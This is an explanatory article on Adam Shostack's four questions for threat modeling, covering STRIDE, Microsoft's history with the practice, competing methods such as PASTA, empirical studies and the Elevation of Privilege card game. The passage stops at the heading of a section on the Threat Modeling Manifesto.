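# Adam Shostack's Four Questions for Threat Modeling and the Threat Modeling Manifesto

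## What threat modeling is and how Shostack's method arose

Threat modeling is the practice of analyzing a representation of a system, usually a diagram, to find security and privacy problems, ideally before anyone builds the system, because a flaw in a drawing costs less to fix than a flaw in finished code. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who was responsible for the practice at Microsoft in the late 2000s, reduced it to four questions. A team begins with "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", goes on to "What are we going to do about it?" and finishes with "Did we do a good job?" The questions came out of years of trial and error at Microsoft, much of it spent learning what ordinary programmers could be expected to do.

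Shostack observed in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a column for Microsoft's developer magazine, that most people already do something like threat modeling at home. They think about their jewelry and photographs, about burglars, and about the building, including any walls, picture windows, or trees that anyone could climb. A threat is something that can go wrong, such as a stranger climbing the tree and getting in through a bedroom window. Shostack uses the word for the burglary, though some security workers use it for the burglar.

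In software, the usual counterpart of the floor plan is a data flow diagram. Circles stand for processes (running code), parallel lines for data stores such as files and databases, rectangles for outside parties such as users or other companies' servers, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Microsoft added a dotted line for the trust boundary, the place where data or control passes between parties with different privileges. The front door of a house is a trust boundary because people inside are allowed to do more than people outside. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a 2008 workshop paper, Shostack writes that Microsoft chose this kind of diagram because engineers understand it quickly and because many attacks move with the data. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

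### STRIDE

The diagram shows a team where to look for threats. Microsoft used STRIDE, a mnemonic whose letters stand for six kinds of threat, to guide what teams looked for. Each kind violates a property that a secure system should have. The examples below mostly follow those in Shostack's column.

| Threat | Property it violates | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (knowing who someone is) | A fake site passes itself off as microsoft.com |
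| Tampering | Integrity (only the right people change things) | Someone alters a packet as it crosses the office network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can plausibly deny what they did) | "I didn't send that e-mail" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer list turns up on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker crashes a web server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization (people do only what they may) | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers |

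*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, lists which of the six STRIDE threats apply to each type of element in a diagram. Processes face all six. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while outside parties face spoofing and repudiation. A team can therefore go through the diagram piece by piece and ask a short list of questions about each.

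Their worked example is an invented company, Fabrikam, which collects sales files from its salespeople's laptops and analyzes them on a server. The first diagram shows data going into an analysis database but nobody reading it. The reader has to be included, even if a designer might call it out of scope, because whoever reads the data matters to its security. They then examine each element for threats. Someone could change or read the figures as they travel from the laptops to the server, or block the server on the last day of the quarter. Someone could also add an entry to the stored list of sales systems and feed in false data. A salesperson could use the collection process to overwrite an old sale and then deny having done it.

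Hernan and colleagues admit that the method has a gap, because nobody can yet show that parts that are each safe from spoofing stay safe once joined, and threats often appear only when systems are combined. Shostack also made "no claim of universal applicability" for the matching of threats to elements, which came from an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities. He suggested that a company that builds web applications might replace the list with its own.

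### Microsoft from 1999 to 2008

STRIDE is older than Shostack's work at Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, an internal memo dated April 1, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every Microsoft product team to go through its six categories during design. They also distinguished three terms that people still confuse. A threat is a possible event with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. For example, a spoofed bank transaction is a threat, and a missing check on message order is the vulnerability that makes it possible.

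In Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack called the memo revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats. He compared it with a paper on smart cards that he and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote at around the same time. In that paper, experts thought hard and shared their results, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg gave other people a way to do some of the thinking themselves.

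Over the next decade Microsoft added more than one new threat modeling process a year, by the count in Shostack's slides for a conference talk (Shostack, 2008). The six-step version in the *Threat Modeling* chapter of Microsoft's guide to web application security began by identifying assets, the things worth protecting. Others added DREAD, which scores each threat on five factors, such as damage and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Shostack objected that DREAD produced numbers without defined scales, which made judgment calls look like calculations.

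The length of these processes is less certain than the usual story suggests. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack says that he found a 17-step process when he started at Microsoft and cut it to five steps, then four. The first step was to list all assumptions, and nobody ever used the list. His writing from the time gives lower figures. Shostack (2007), in *the trouble with threat modeling*, put the maximum at 11 steps, and his 2008 paper counted nine in the company's own book on secure development. He may have had another of the many variants in mind, but the figures from 2007 and 2008 deserve more trust. Softpedia's *The 5 Steps to Microsoft Threat Modeling Process*, a news report on the 2007 version, lists the five steps as vision (the security goals), model, identify threats, mitigate and validate. By 2008 Shostack no longer counted vision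 as a step.

Shostack described other faults besides the number of steps. Microsoft had decided that the teams building each feature should do their own threat modeling, so that everyone would think about security early, but the methods came from experts and suited experts. His example is the step called "asset enumeration", applied to a Windows graphics library. A security expert might be able to say what assets a graphics library owns, but anyone else would get stuck, not knowing whether they were allowed to skip the step. Jargon such as "repudiation" also led programmers to conclude that the process was for experts, that they weren't experts, and that they could stop paying attention.

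Threat modeling was also poorly integrated with the rest of development. Few people asked to see a threat model, so teams had little reason to keep one up to date. Teams also couldn't tell when they had finished, because nobody had said how much detail a diagram needed or how many threats were enough. The threats they found had no obvious place in the bug-tracking system. The remedies in Shostack's 2008 paper mostly aim to make threat modeling part of normal development work. He recommends that teams record threats as bugs and defenses as features, because developers already know what to do with both. He also recommends that colleagues open security discussions by asking "can I see your threat model", which creates some peer pressure to have a good one.

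When an anonymous reviewer asked for evidence that the approaches were the right ones, Shostack replied that he did not claim they were, only that they were useful for the problems Microsoft had faced.

### The 2014 book

Shostack turned this experience into a textbook, *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. It keeps the four steps (model the system, find threats, address them, check the work) and adds a plain question to each. O'Reilly's extract from the book's opening part, *Getting Started*, shows the early wording. The first question was "What are you building?" and the last asked whether you did "a decent job of analysis".

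The book compares three places to start: the assets, the attackers or the software. O'Reilly's extract from the second chapter, *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, calls software "usually the most appropriate" focus. The reasons go back to Microsoft. Software developers know their own design and can draw it on a whiteboard, but they may not know who will attack it or, as the graphics library showed, be able to say what its assets are. Shostack had written in his magazine column that reasoning from the attacker works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. A first-edition passage that he later removed, and now posts with the chapter *Attack Trees* (2014), advises drawing the whole system first and then starting at the trust boundaries, since threats tend to cluster there. Microsoft had learned from experience the problem with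 modeling parts separately. Its rules required a threat model for "all new features", so each team modeled its own feature, and the pieces proved very hard to join up afterwards.

Shostack compares threat modeling techniques to toys. Some are like a model airplane kit, which builds one thing accurately and nothing else. Others are like construction sets, whose pieces a builder can rearrange. He likens data flow diagrams and STRIDE to Lego because a team can add other techniques to them. In *Experimental Approaches*, the eighteenth chapter of his book, Shostack (2014) gives an example from Microsoft, a review in which two teams compare what each assumes about the data they exchange. But the pieces are interchangeable only within a set. He likens the "kill chain", which follows an intrusion through seven phases from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, to an Erector Set, so combining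 it with STRIDE could be awkward.

### Three practices Shostack argues against

The same chapter lists many ways to fail, and the one Shostack has objected to longest is telling people to think like an attacker. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, a 2008 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he asked readers to think like a professional chef instead. Most people have no idea how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour, and telling them to imagine it doesn't help. Programmers know as little about attackers, and many are embarrassed to admit it. In the 2014 chapter, he adds that lists of attackers' goals and techniques can help, but that learning them takes attention people also need for the system itself. In a later post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), he clarified that what real attackers do still matters, but that defenders don't have to "walk a mile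 in their shoes".

The best reply came in the comments under the 2008 post. John Kelsey, who had worked as a security consultant, wrote that designers usually like their systems and spend their time on why an attack is impossible. He had often found serious problems just by sitting with a designer and asking "why can't I do X". The designer often had all the information needed to see the flaw but had never looked for it. This supports the advice, and Shostack cites Kelsey in his book when he allows that the phrase may put people in the right mood. But the person asking the questions in Kelsey's story was an expert, and Kelsey also says that he doesn't know how to teach the attacker's mindset. Another commenter, Ryan Russell, first defended the advice as a push to learn a skill. He ended by agreeing that you can teach it to a programmer but that this tends not to work with programmers in general.

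Shostack also objects to the instruction to begin by listing all assumptions. He argues that this is impossible, using the example "I assume readers of this book speak English." That sentence itself assumes that people will read the book rather than listen to it, that nobody will translate it, and that English is a single, definite thing. People also can't know in advance which of their assumptions will matter to a colleague with different expertise. The task is therefore endless, and putting it first stops people from starting. He recommends writing assumptions down as they come up, because they often contain hidden problems.

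Shostack also objects to ending the work with a report. Consultants did much of the early threat modeling and delivered reports, which their customers used to file bugs or, perhaps more often, ignored. He doesn't think reports are bad in themselves, since a good analysis can feed into requirements and test plans.

### The case for starting from assets or attackers

Shostack grants that each approach he criticizes has advocates who have used it successfully, but he judges a method by whether it works for people other than its inventor. He concedes that assets are easier to model in a running system than in boxed software, and that a team with nothing to protect shouldn't bother with threat modeling. He objects to starting with assets, and writes that few software projects would get far if they started by asking "What gives meaning to your life?", though that is an important question too.

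Supporters of asset-centered methods often want to analyze something larger than a design. OCTAVE, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, starts with an organization's critical information and identifies threats to it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) build the analysis around selected data in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. They want organizations to use it to manage risk instead of relying only on generic "best practice" advice. Starting with assets makes sense for a hospital deciding how to protect its patient records, and Shostack's graphics library example doesn't show otherwise. Microsoft has since presented system-, attacker- and asset-focused modeling as options in its training unit *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*.

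The sharper criticism is that STRIDE neglects the attacker. Tony UcedaVélez co-created PASTA, a seven-stage method that runs from business objectives through threat intelligence and simulated attacks to a ranking of risks. He argues in *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies* that a team using STRIDE may learn that information disclosure is possible, but not who would want the information, how they would reach it or what the loss would cost. His company, VerSprite, says more bluntly in *The Threat Modeling Process* that many threat models contain no adversaries or motives, and that the result "looks thorough and prioritizes nothing". VerSprite sells PASTA services and software, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism. The point about priorities still holds, because STRIDE has no built-in ranking and Shostack had rejected DREAD, the ranking that Microsoft tried. UcedaVélez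 still suggests using STRIDE inside PASTA to list the threats.

How much considering attackers adds to threat modeling depends partly on the product. A bank can find out a fair amount about who attacks banks. Microsoft sold the same software to almost everyone, which Shostack noted makes attackers' resources and motives hard to estimate. The benefit depends even more on who is available to do the work. VerSprite's *Why Threat Free Threat Modeling Doesn't Work* says that the talents of people who break software "are not innate to everyone", which is close to what Shostack had been saying since 2008. VerSprite's solution is to bring together people who break software and people who build it. Shostack reported that Microsoft had also found that threat modeling works better with a security expert present, but one wasn't always available.

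## The four questions, step by step

Shostack kept revising the questions after his book appeared. Packt's *How To Use This Book*, an extract from the first edition, gives the 2014 wording in full.

| Step | 2014 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Model the system | What are you building? | What are we working on? |
| Find threats | What can go wrong with it once it's built? | What can go wrong? |
| Address them | What should you do about those things that can go wrong? | What are we going to do about it? |
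| Check the work | Did you do a decent job of analysis? | Did we do a good job? |

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the changes and calls rephrasing the questions a common mistake, because other wordings often lose flexibility. A consultant says "you" to a client, and the word sets security people apart from everyone else. "We" includes the people doing the work and encourages a team to be clear about whose view it is taking. For example, a mobile app and its servers often belong to separate teams, each best placed to deal with threats to its own part.

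The questions leave the choice of technique open. The following invented example shows how a team might use them. A company is writing a web application for expense claims. Employees file claims in a browser, and managers approve them there. A server stores the claims in a database and sends the approved ones to an outside payment service, which pays the money into the employee's bank account.

### What are we working on?

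The team starts with what its members know about the system and ends with a picture they all accept. People often sketch on a whiteboard and later turn the sketch into a data flow diagram. For the expense application, the server is a circle and the database is a pair of parallel lines. The browser and the payment service are rectangles because the team doesn't control them. Arrows run both ways between the server and each of the other three elements, for a total of six. One trust boundary lies between the browser and the server, and another between the server and the payment service.

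Other diagrams also work. A state machine, which shows the states something can be in and what moves it between them, would suit a claim that goes from draft to submitted, approved and paid. Shostack doesn't want the question to be reduced to "Show me your data flow diagram."

Shostack replaced "building" with "working on" because "building" suggests that a team has to analyze the whole product, including parts it finished long ago. Changing those parts takes a lot of work, so threat modeling can turn into long arguments about old decisions. Teams that work in short cycles can add "right now" to the new wording. The parts a team is working on are already changing, so it can make security fixes along with the other changes. If the expense team is adding the payment service this month, it can start with the two arrows to and from that service.

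The narrower scope departs from Shostack's earlier advice to draw the whole system first, which appeared in a first-edition passage that he later removed. In 2024 he warned that as analysts take in larger and larger views, a smaller share of their findings is useful to the team. Both positions are reasonable, but a small scope makes it easier to miss threats that arise between the parts. The expense team might assume that the payment company rejects duplicate payments, while the payment company assumes that its customers never send any. The review in Shostack's book, in which two teams compare their assumptions, could catch this, but nothing in the question prompts anyone to hold one.

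### What can go wrong?

The team now goes through the diagram and lists threats. Shostack deliberately kept security vocabulary out of the question. Executives may not know which technical details lead to the problems they worry about, engineers may struggle to describe the damage to the business, and some specialists fixate on what counts as a threat. He has written a book about STRIDE but still thinks people should be able to take part without knowing it.

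A beginner may need more help than the plain question gives. Shostack's removed passage suggests three ways to go through a diagram: follow whatever crosses each trust boundary, take the elements one by one, or take the kinds of threat one by one ("Where are the spoofing threats in this diagram?"). Using STRIDE, the expense team might find these threats:

- Tampering: an employee files a $40 taxi fare, waits for the manager's approval, and changes the amount to $400 before the server sends the payment.
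- Information disclosure: a thief copies the database and gets the bank account numbers that employees type into each claim.
- Denial of service: an attacker floods the payment service with traffic, and it makes no payments for a day.

### What experiments on STRIDE found

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well beginners find threats with STRIDE. They studied 57 computer science master's students from three years of a university course, working in teams of about four. In the first two years, 41 students analyzed a newspaper publisher's system that had no security features yet. They attended lectures on STRIDE, drew a data flow diagram and worked through Microsoft's catalog of 12 threat trees, which break the kinds of threat down into specific cases. Two of the researchers then judged the threats the teams reported.

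On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of existing threats that a team finds, averaged 0.36. The students found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 if the time includes writing them up. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

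In the third year, 16 students analyzed a version of the system with authentication and access controls. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 before. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. Only four teams took part, so the lower figures may be due to chance.

The recall figure looks worse than it is. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalog and applied to the system but was missing from the team's report. They did not weight threats by severity, so a team could score badly by leaving out trivial ones. Teams also got no credit for real threats outside the catalog. The students had to list their assumptions at the start, which Shostack advises against.

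*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two ways to apply STRIDE. The 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, had about two hours to analyze a home monitoring system. Some examined the system's diagram one element at a time, while others examined one interaction at a time, such as an actuator sending a command to the system's gateway.

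The pairs who went by element found 2.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 0.40. Those who went by interaction found 3.57, with a precision of 0.43. The differences were not statistically significant, but an equivalence test did not show that the two variants were equivalent either, so the results don't settle which is better. In the original experiment, which had 110 students, going by element did slightly better. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall. Precision was low partly because they marked a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or the assumption behind it. One pair listed 70 threats, of which 63 were marked incorrect.

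Neither study tested the four questions. Both gave students a documented system and asked them to find threats, so the students didn't have to decide what to work on, choose which threats to fix or deal with the consequences. The studies also had no comparison group that was asked only "What can go wrong?", so they can't show how much STRIDE adds to that question. Professionals who know their own system might also do better than students who are new to one.

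Scandariato and colleagues did notice one effect on the security requirements, which the teams in the third year wrote both before and after using STRIDE. At first the teams assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, time limits on sessions and monitoring of login attempts. This is encouraging, but a second attempt might have been better even without STRIDE.

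Finding threats is only part of the work. In *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) describe a project that took experts at the consultancy Toreon 45 hours. The experts spent 16 hours finding and analyzing threats, and most of the rest drawing the system and reviewing and presenting the results. Yskout and colleagues complain that research has concentrated on finding threats.

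### What are we going to do about it?

For each threat on the list, the team chooses a response and records any resulting work. On his public page about the questions, *Shostack's Four Question Frame for Threat Modeling*, Shostack says he dropped "should" to focus on action. The phrase "going to do" also means that threat modeling can end once the team has added the work to its list of planned tasks. He argues that some people count the work of fixing threats as part of threat modeling, which makes it look slow and heavy, even though people don't count fixing bugs as part of testing.

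Shostack avoids asking "How are we going to fix that?" because a fix is only one possible response. A team can mitigate a threat by making it less likely or less harmful, eliminate it by removing whatever makes it possible, accept it, or transfer it so that somebody else bears the loss.

The expense team mitigates the tampering threat by having the server refuse any change to a claim after approval. It eliminates the threat of disclosing account numbers by deleting that field from the form, since the payment service already has them. Shostack gives a similar example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of IDs which the company never uses again. The team accepts the threat of a day without payments because employees can wait a day to be repaid for a taxi. If it worried more about the payment service paying claims twice, it could transfer that threat through a contract that makes the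 payment company cover the loss.

A defense can have threats of its own. The removed passage gives the example of a car thief who breaks a window and then has to get past the ignition. A steering-wheel lock defends against that next step. In the expense application, an employee who can no longer edit an approved claim might ask a friend who administers the database to do it. The team can look for such threats later, while it builds the feature and the details are fresh.

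Accepting a threat takes no work, so it's easy to do without telling anyone. Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy for medical device makers, tells its clients never to accept or transfer a threat "in silence", and to record their reason when they do either. The expense team's reason would no longer hold if the company began paying wages through the same service.

### Did we do a good job?

At first this question meant a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and filed them as bugs, and had fixed the problems. Shostack later found that people also need a chance to reflect, because any new task is frustrating and many give up early. He suggests asking them whether they would do threat modeling again and whether they would recommend it to colleagues. If they would do it again but not recommend it, the process probably needs work. Over a longer period, a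 company can look for less rework, or for fewer and milder problems in penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system.

The expense team has tickets for two threats and a written reason for accepting the third. But its diagram shows one browser for both employees and managers, who have different privileges. Once the team draws two browsers, it can easily see an elevation of privilege threat that is probably worse than anything on the original list. An employee could approve their own claim by sending the server the same request that a manager's browser sends.

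Shostack's removed passage gives two tests for when a team can stop looking for threats: the team has filed bugs, and everyone agrees that the diagram represents the system. It also gives a rule for teams using STRIDE, which is to expect about five threats per element. The first expense diagram has ten elements, counting the arrows, so the rule gives about 50 threats. An earlier formula, which Shostack dropped as too much work for about the same answer, weights processes, flows, stores and outside parties differently. It gives about 32 for this diagram, so the rule of five is rough, but three threats is far too few by either count.

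The rule might have helped Scandariato's students. In the first two years, an average team reported 26 threats for a diagram of 14 elements, fewer than two per element. A team that expected five per element would have had a reason to keep looking. But a team can also reach the number by padding its list, and Mbaka and Tuma's pair with 70 threats would easily have met it.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a 2020 statement by Shostack and fourteen others, words the question differently. Its section *What is threat modeling?* asks "Did we do a good enough job?" Yskout and colleagues had already used that wording in a paper for a conference that May. According to Shostack, the Manifesto focused on organizations that are just starting. "Good enough" lets them judge their work right away, without some arbitrary measure of "good".

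Shostack keeps "good" because he thinks "good enough" draws attention away from the long term, and because it is hard to assess too. On his public page he writes that he appreciates "the lessened pressure" but misses "the aspiration". He adds that he regularly asks the "good enough" version himself, since the goal is to improve a system and not to be good at threat modeling. "Good enough" seems kinder and more useful for a team's first attempt, while a team that has done this for years can ask for more. Neither wording comes with a standard, and Yskout and colleagues list validated measures of a threat model's quality among the things researchers still have to develop.

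### Ranking the threats

None of the four questions covers how likely a threat is or which one to deal with first. Wendy Nather, a security analyst, raised this with Shostack while he was at Microsoft. In *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he quotes her view that no threat modeling is complete "without considering probability too". He agreed probability is important but thought threat modeling should end with a list of bugs, because development teams sort their bugs anyway and ranking the threats first means judging them twice. He also suspected that companies would then leave security experts out of the meeting where people decide which bugs to fix. Nather was happy to judge them twice because she thought threat modeling belongs in design, before anyone has written the bugs.

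Microsoft sorts security bugs with a "bug bar", a table of severity levels. Its *Prioritize security issues* rates breaches that expose sensitive information as "critical" and issues that make a system unusable with no known workaround as "important". By that standard, the theft of account numbers would rank above the day without payments, and nobody would have to estimate how likely either was.

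Shostack has since become more hostile to risk calculations. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*, he still reserved formal risk assessment for hard decisions and for threats that engineering can't fully remove. Engineers design a bridge for the loads they anticipate without starting from risk management, and software teams can deal with many threats in the same way, for example by encrypting a connection. By November 2025, according to SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec*, he was telling a conference to "stop doing risk", arguing that nobody can measure the likelihood of rare events. He would rather set priorities by factors such as the cost and effects of a fix. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Zen and the art of not quantifying risk* suggests that rough estimates, like T-shirt sizes, may be enough.

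Shostack puts ranking threats under "What are we going to do about it?" In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he warns against doing it earlier, because people then tend to rank whatever came to mind first, stop once they have a few serious-looking items, and never return to the rest.

PASTA has ranking built in. UcedaVélez, its co-creator, treats a threat as relevant only if the system supports something the organization values, a credible attacker has a motive or an opportunity, a usable weakness exists, a workable path leads from that weakness to the attacker's goal, and success would do real damage. But the ranking isn't objective. His company, VerSprite, acknowledges in *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling* that ten analysts working on a hundred systems would have ten somewhat different ideas of high, medium and low impact.

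That admission supports Shostack's doubts about risk numbers, but T-shirt sizes depend on judgment too. His reply to Nather works for a company like Microsoft, which has a severity table and regular meetings to sort bugs, as long as someone who understands security attends them. The objection still holds for a small company that has neither, because it is left with a list of threats and no advice on where to start.

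### Who uses the questions

Shostack's claims about the questions' adoption have grown broader. *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2026) names Google, Amazon and the US government as adopters. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), a summary of his August talk at the Black Hat security conference, calls the questions standard "from Anthropic and Google to MITRE and the FDA". MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and the FDA regulates medical devices in the US.

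As evidence, Shostack's public page links to an article on how Google does threat modeling, a post on Amazon's cloud security blog, and a threat modeling handbook from the US government agency that runs Medicare. It has no link for Anthropic, so his own statement is the only evidence for that claim.

The claims about MITRE and the FDA both seem to involve the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), by MITRE and MDIC, a medical device innovation consortium. Blue Goat Cyber credits the playbook as the source of the four questions it uses with clients, including the "good enough" version of the last one. The FDA paid for the playbook, but according to a notice at the front, its contents "do not constitute agency guidance, policy, or recommendations". The playbook is good evidence of MITRE's interest in the questions, but it doesn't show that the FDA uses them itself or expects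 device makers to.

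## The card game and the Manifesto: threat modeling by non-specialists

Shostack's card game and the Threat Modeling Manifesto both rest on the claim that people without security training can and should do threat modeling. Some security workers doubt this. An IEEE reviewer of Shostack's 2014 book expects the "more jaded" to object that "most developers couldn't spot a security problem if they stepped in it". The main counterargument is that developers know their own system better than security professionals do, a point the University of Edinburgh makes in a student tutorial that uses the game.

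### How the game works

The game shares its name, Elevation of Privilege, with one of the STRIDE threats. Shostack made it at Microsoft because he wanted everyone there to be able to do security work. *Let's Play! Raising the Stakes for Threat Modeling With Card Games* (Fiscutean, 2022) reports that Shostack's first attempt was a software tool that "honestly, was tedious". He asked himself what the opposite of tedious was and arrived at games.

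According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, Shostack created the card game Elevation of Privilege in 2010, after hearing the computer scientist Laurie Williams describe her game Protection Poker. *Effectiveness of Using Card Games to Teach Threat Modeling* (Thompson and Takabi, 2016) explains that Protection Poker players discuss each planned feature, estimate how easy an attack would be and how much the assets are worth, and combine the two into a measure of risk. Shostack's game has no risk estimates and plays more like Spades.

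The rules come with the original deck, Microsoft's *EoP Cards* (2009). Three to six players draw a diagram of their own system and then deal the cards. The six suits are the six kinds of threat in STRIDE, and each card describes an attack in a sentence. Whoever holds the 3 of Tampering leads. The others play clockwise and must follow suit if they can. The highest card of the suit led wins the trick, unless somebody plays a card from the trump suit, Elevation of Privilege.

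Players read each card aloud and say how the attack could happen in the system they are modeling. Finding a threat earns one point and winning the trick earns another. If players disagree about whether a threat is real, the rules suggest asking whether the team would accept a bug report, a feature request or a design change for it. An ace stands for an attack that isn't on any other card. In the appendix on the cards in his 2014 book, Shostack lets the group decide how strictly to judge aces, and suggests being lenient with beginners and strict with experts.

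Suppose four people from the company with the expense application play the first trick.

| Player | Card | Attack on the card | Threat in the expense application | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 3 of Tampering | Exploiting a homemade integrity check | The team invented its own checksum for messages to the payment service, and an attacker could forge it | 1 |
| Designer | 9 of Tampering | Controlling "state information" | The browser sends each claim's status, so an employee could change "submitted" to "approved" | 1 |
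| Database administrator | Queen of Tampering | Changing data after the system has checked it | None found | 0 |
| Developer, who has no Tampering cards | 5 of Elevation of Privilege | Sending data by a route with different checks | The server enforces the spending limit on typed claims but not on claims uploaded as a spreadsheet | 2 |

The developer wins the trick with the lowest trump in the 2009 deck and leads the next one. The administrator gets nothing for a Queen, but two optional rules would help. After the third trick, players may pass on cards they can't use, and they can earn extra points by adding threats to someone else's card.

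Players disagree about whether to count threats that the system already guards against. Under the rules' test, a solved problem might not count, since nobody would file a bug for it. Crawley (2024), in *Threat Modeling Gameplay with EoP*, a manual for the game, counts it anyway. If the tester's team had used standard cryptography, the tester would still score, and the team would record both the threat and the defense. Crawley recommends this because the company may later have to show that it took care. Microsoft's wiki page on the game also advises counting such threats, because doing so speeds up play.

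### Why cards, and which cards

Shostack had long objected to telling programmers to think like an attacker, and he told Fiscutean that the cards are meant to "cleverly sidestep that". A player only has to ask whether one sentence applies to one diagram. The game also has social advantages. tl;dr sec's *Game On! Adding Privacy to Threat Modeling*, a summary of a talk by Shostack and Mark Vinkovits of the software company LogMeIn, explains that a junior engineer may feel uncomfortable asking a senior developer whether a component is insecure. In a game, asking is part of taking a turn, and everyone has to take one, including people from cultures that discourage criticism of others' ideas.

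Shostack worked on the wording through about half a dozen prototypes, watching people struggle with them. He also wanted a physical deck because it "draws attention" and lets people point at things, according to his paper on the game. The paper is quoted in *Elevation of Privilege (EoP) Threat Modeling Card Game*, a product page from Agile Stationery, which prints the cards. When people don't want to play a game in a meeting, he asks them to give it 15 minutes and then decide.

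Descriptions of the game give different card counts because they refer to different editions, and some count cards that aren't for play. The 2009 deck has 74 threat cards. Six full suits of 13 would make 78, but Shostack and his colleagues couldn't think of threats common enough for the 2 of Tampering or for the 2, 3 and 4 of Elevation of Privilege. Thompson and Takabi give 84 for the original game, a count that probably includes instruction cards. The current standard deck has 88 cards, of which 78 are threats, and an edition with a privacy suit has 102.

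In 2022 Shostack filled the four gaps. On the new cards, an attacker tampers with the system that builds the software, compromises a key supplier, gets into the cloud service that manages a company's devices, or escapes from a sandbox. Three new Denial of Service cards cover draining a replaceable battery, draining one that is hard to replace (as in a medical implant), and running up the cloud bill. The announcement on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Elevation of Privilege*, gives the number of new cards as seven but lists eight, one of which was already in the 2009 deck. Shostack also replaced jargon, changing "ACLs" to "permissions", for example.

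The 2 of Repudiation, an old card that is still relevant, describes an attacker who sends harmful data through a log. Shostack now calls it the "log4j card", after the logging software whose flaw caused widespread alarm in December 2021. But he admits in his book that the game covers repudiation less well than the other threats.

### Does playing help?

*Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game* (Tøndel, Oyetoyan and colleagues, 2018) reports a case study of several agile software projects at a university, prompted by anecdotal evidence that few real development projects used the game. The game helped participants discuss and learn about security, but it seems to have had little effect on the software they were developing. Participants had trouble with the gameplay, the relevance of the hints and the time the game took. A case study can't show whether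 another method would have worked better.

Thompson and Takabi did make a comparison, using a related game called Cornucopia. Colin Watson created it in 2012 for OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The game keeps the tricks and trumps but replaces the STRIDE suits with web security topics, such as authentication and cryptography. Thompson and Takabi randomly assigned 33 students on a security course to play Cornucopia and 34 to discuss the same case, an online shop, without cards. Both groups had to write a list of security requirements. The students took the same 16-question quiz shortly before the exercise and a week after it.

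| Year and group | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Cornucopia | 8.53 | 8.65 | 0.12 |
| 2015, discussion | 9.73 | 9.87 | 0.14 |
| 2016, Cornucopia | 9.25 | 9.31 | 0.06 |
| 2016, discussion | 9.16 | 9.37 | 0.21 |

All the gains are tiny, and in both years the students who just talked gained slightly more. Thompson and Takabi still conclude that the game was effective, because players improved more on certain questions. On a question about network permissions, for example, the players' average rose by 19% while the discussion group's fell by 5%. But on another question the discussion group's average rose by 31% while the players' stayed level. With 16 questions and so few students, some gaps like these will appear by chance, and Thompson and Takabi report no significance tests.

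Both groups of students found the exercise hard to understand but wanted it to stay in the course. The discussion group gave higher ratings on most questions, but the players were more confident that they had identified the key security requirements. Thompson and Takabi blame the short time available and many of the graduate students' lack of experience with card games.

The quiz was also a poor test of threat modeling. It tested recall of facts and definitions, such as that an IP address is the Internet equivalent of a mailing address. Scores for the lists of requirements would have been closer to what the game is for, but Thompson and Takabi report none. Their experiment gives no reason to prefer Cornucopia to a discussion for learning web security, and it doesn't show which group was better at finding threats. Shostack welcomed the study in *Do Games Teach Security?* on the Shostack +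 Friends Blog, writing, "We have anecdotes, but to improve, we must test and measure."

Most of the other evidence is still anecdotal. LogMeIn used Shostack's game for all its threat modeling for two years, and Vinkovits reported that nearly every session turned up at least two or three serious issues that nobody had raised before. That is encouraging, but the same people might have found those issues by studying the diagram for as long without the cards. *Gamified Threat Modeling*, from the energy company Equinor, is more mixed. It praises the collaboration and the ready-made threats but warns of many false positives and sessions of two hours or more.

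Crawley mentions that some teams drop the competition and discuss a suit card by card, which he also considers effective. If he is right, much of the benefit may come from the hints and the conversation rather than the game. No published trial seems to have measured their effect separately from the game's.

### What the Manifesto asks of a team

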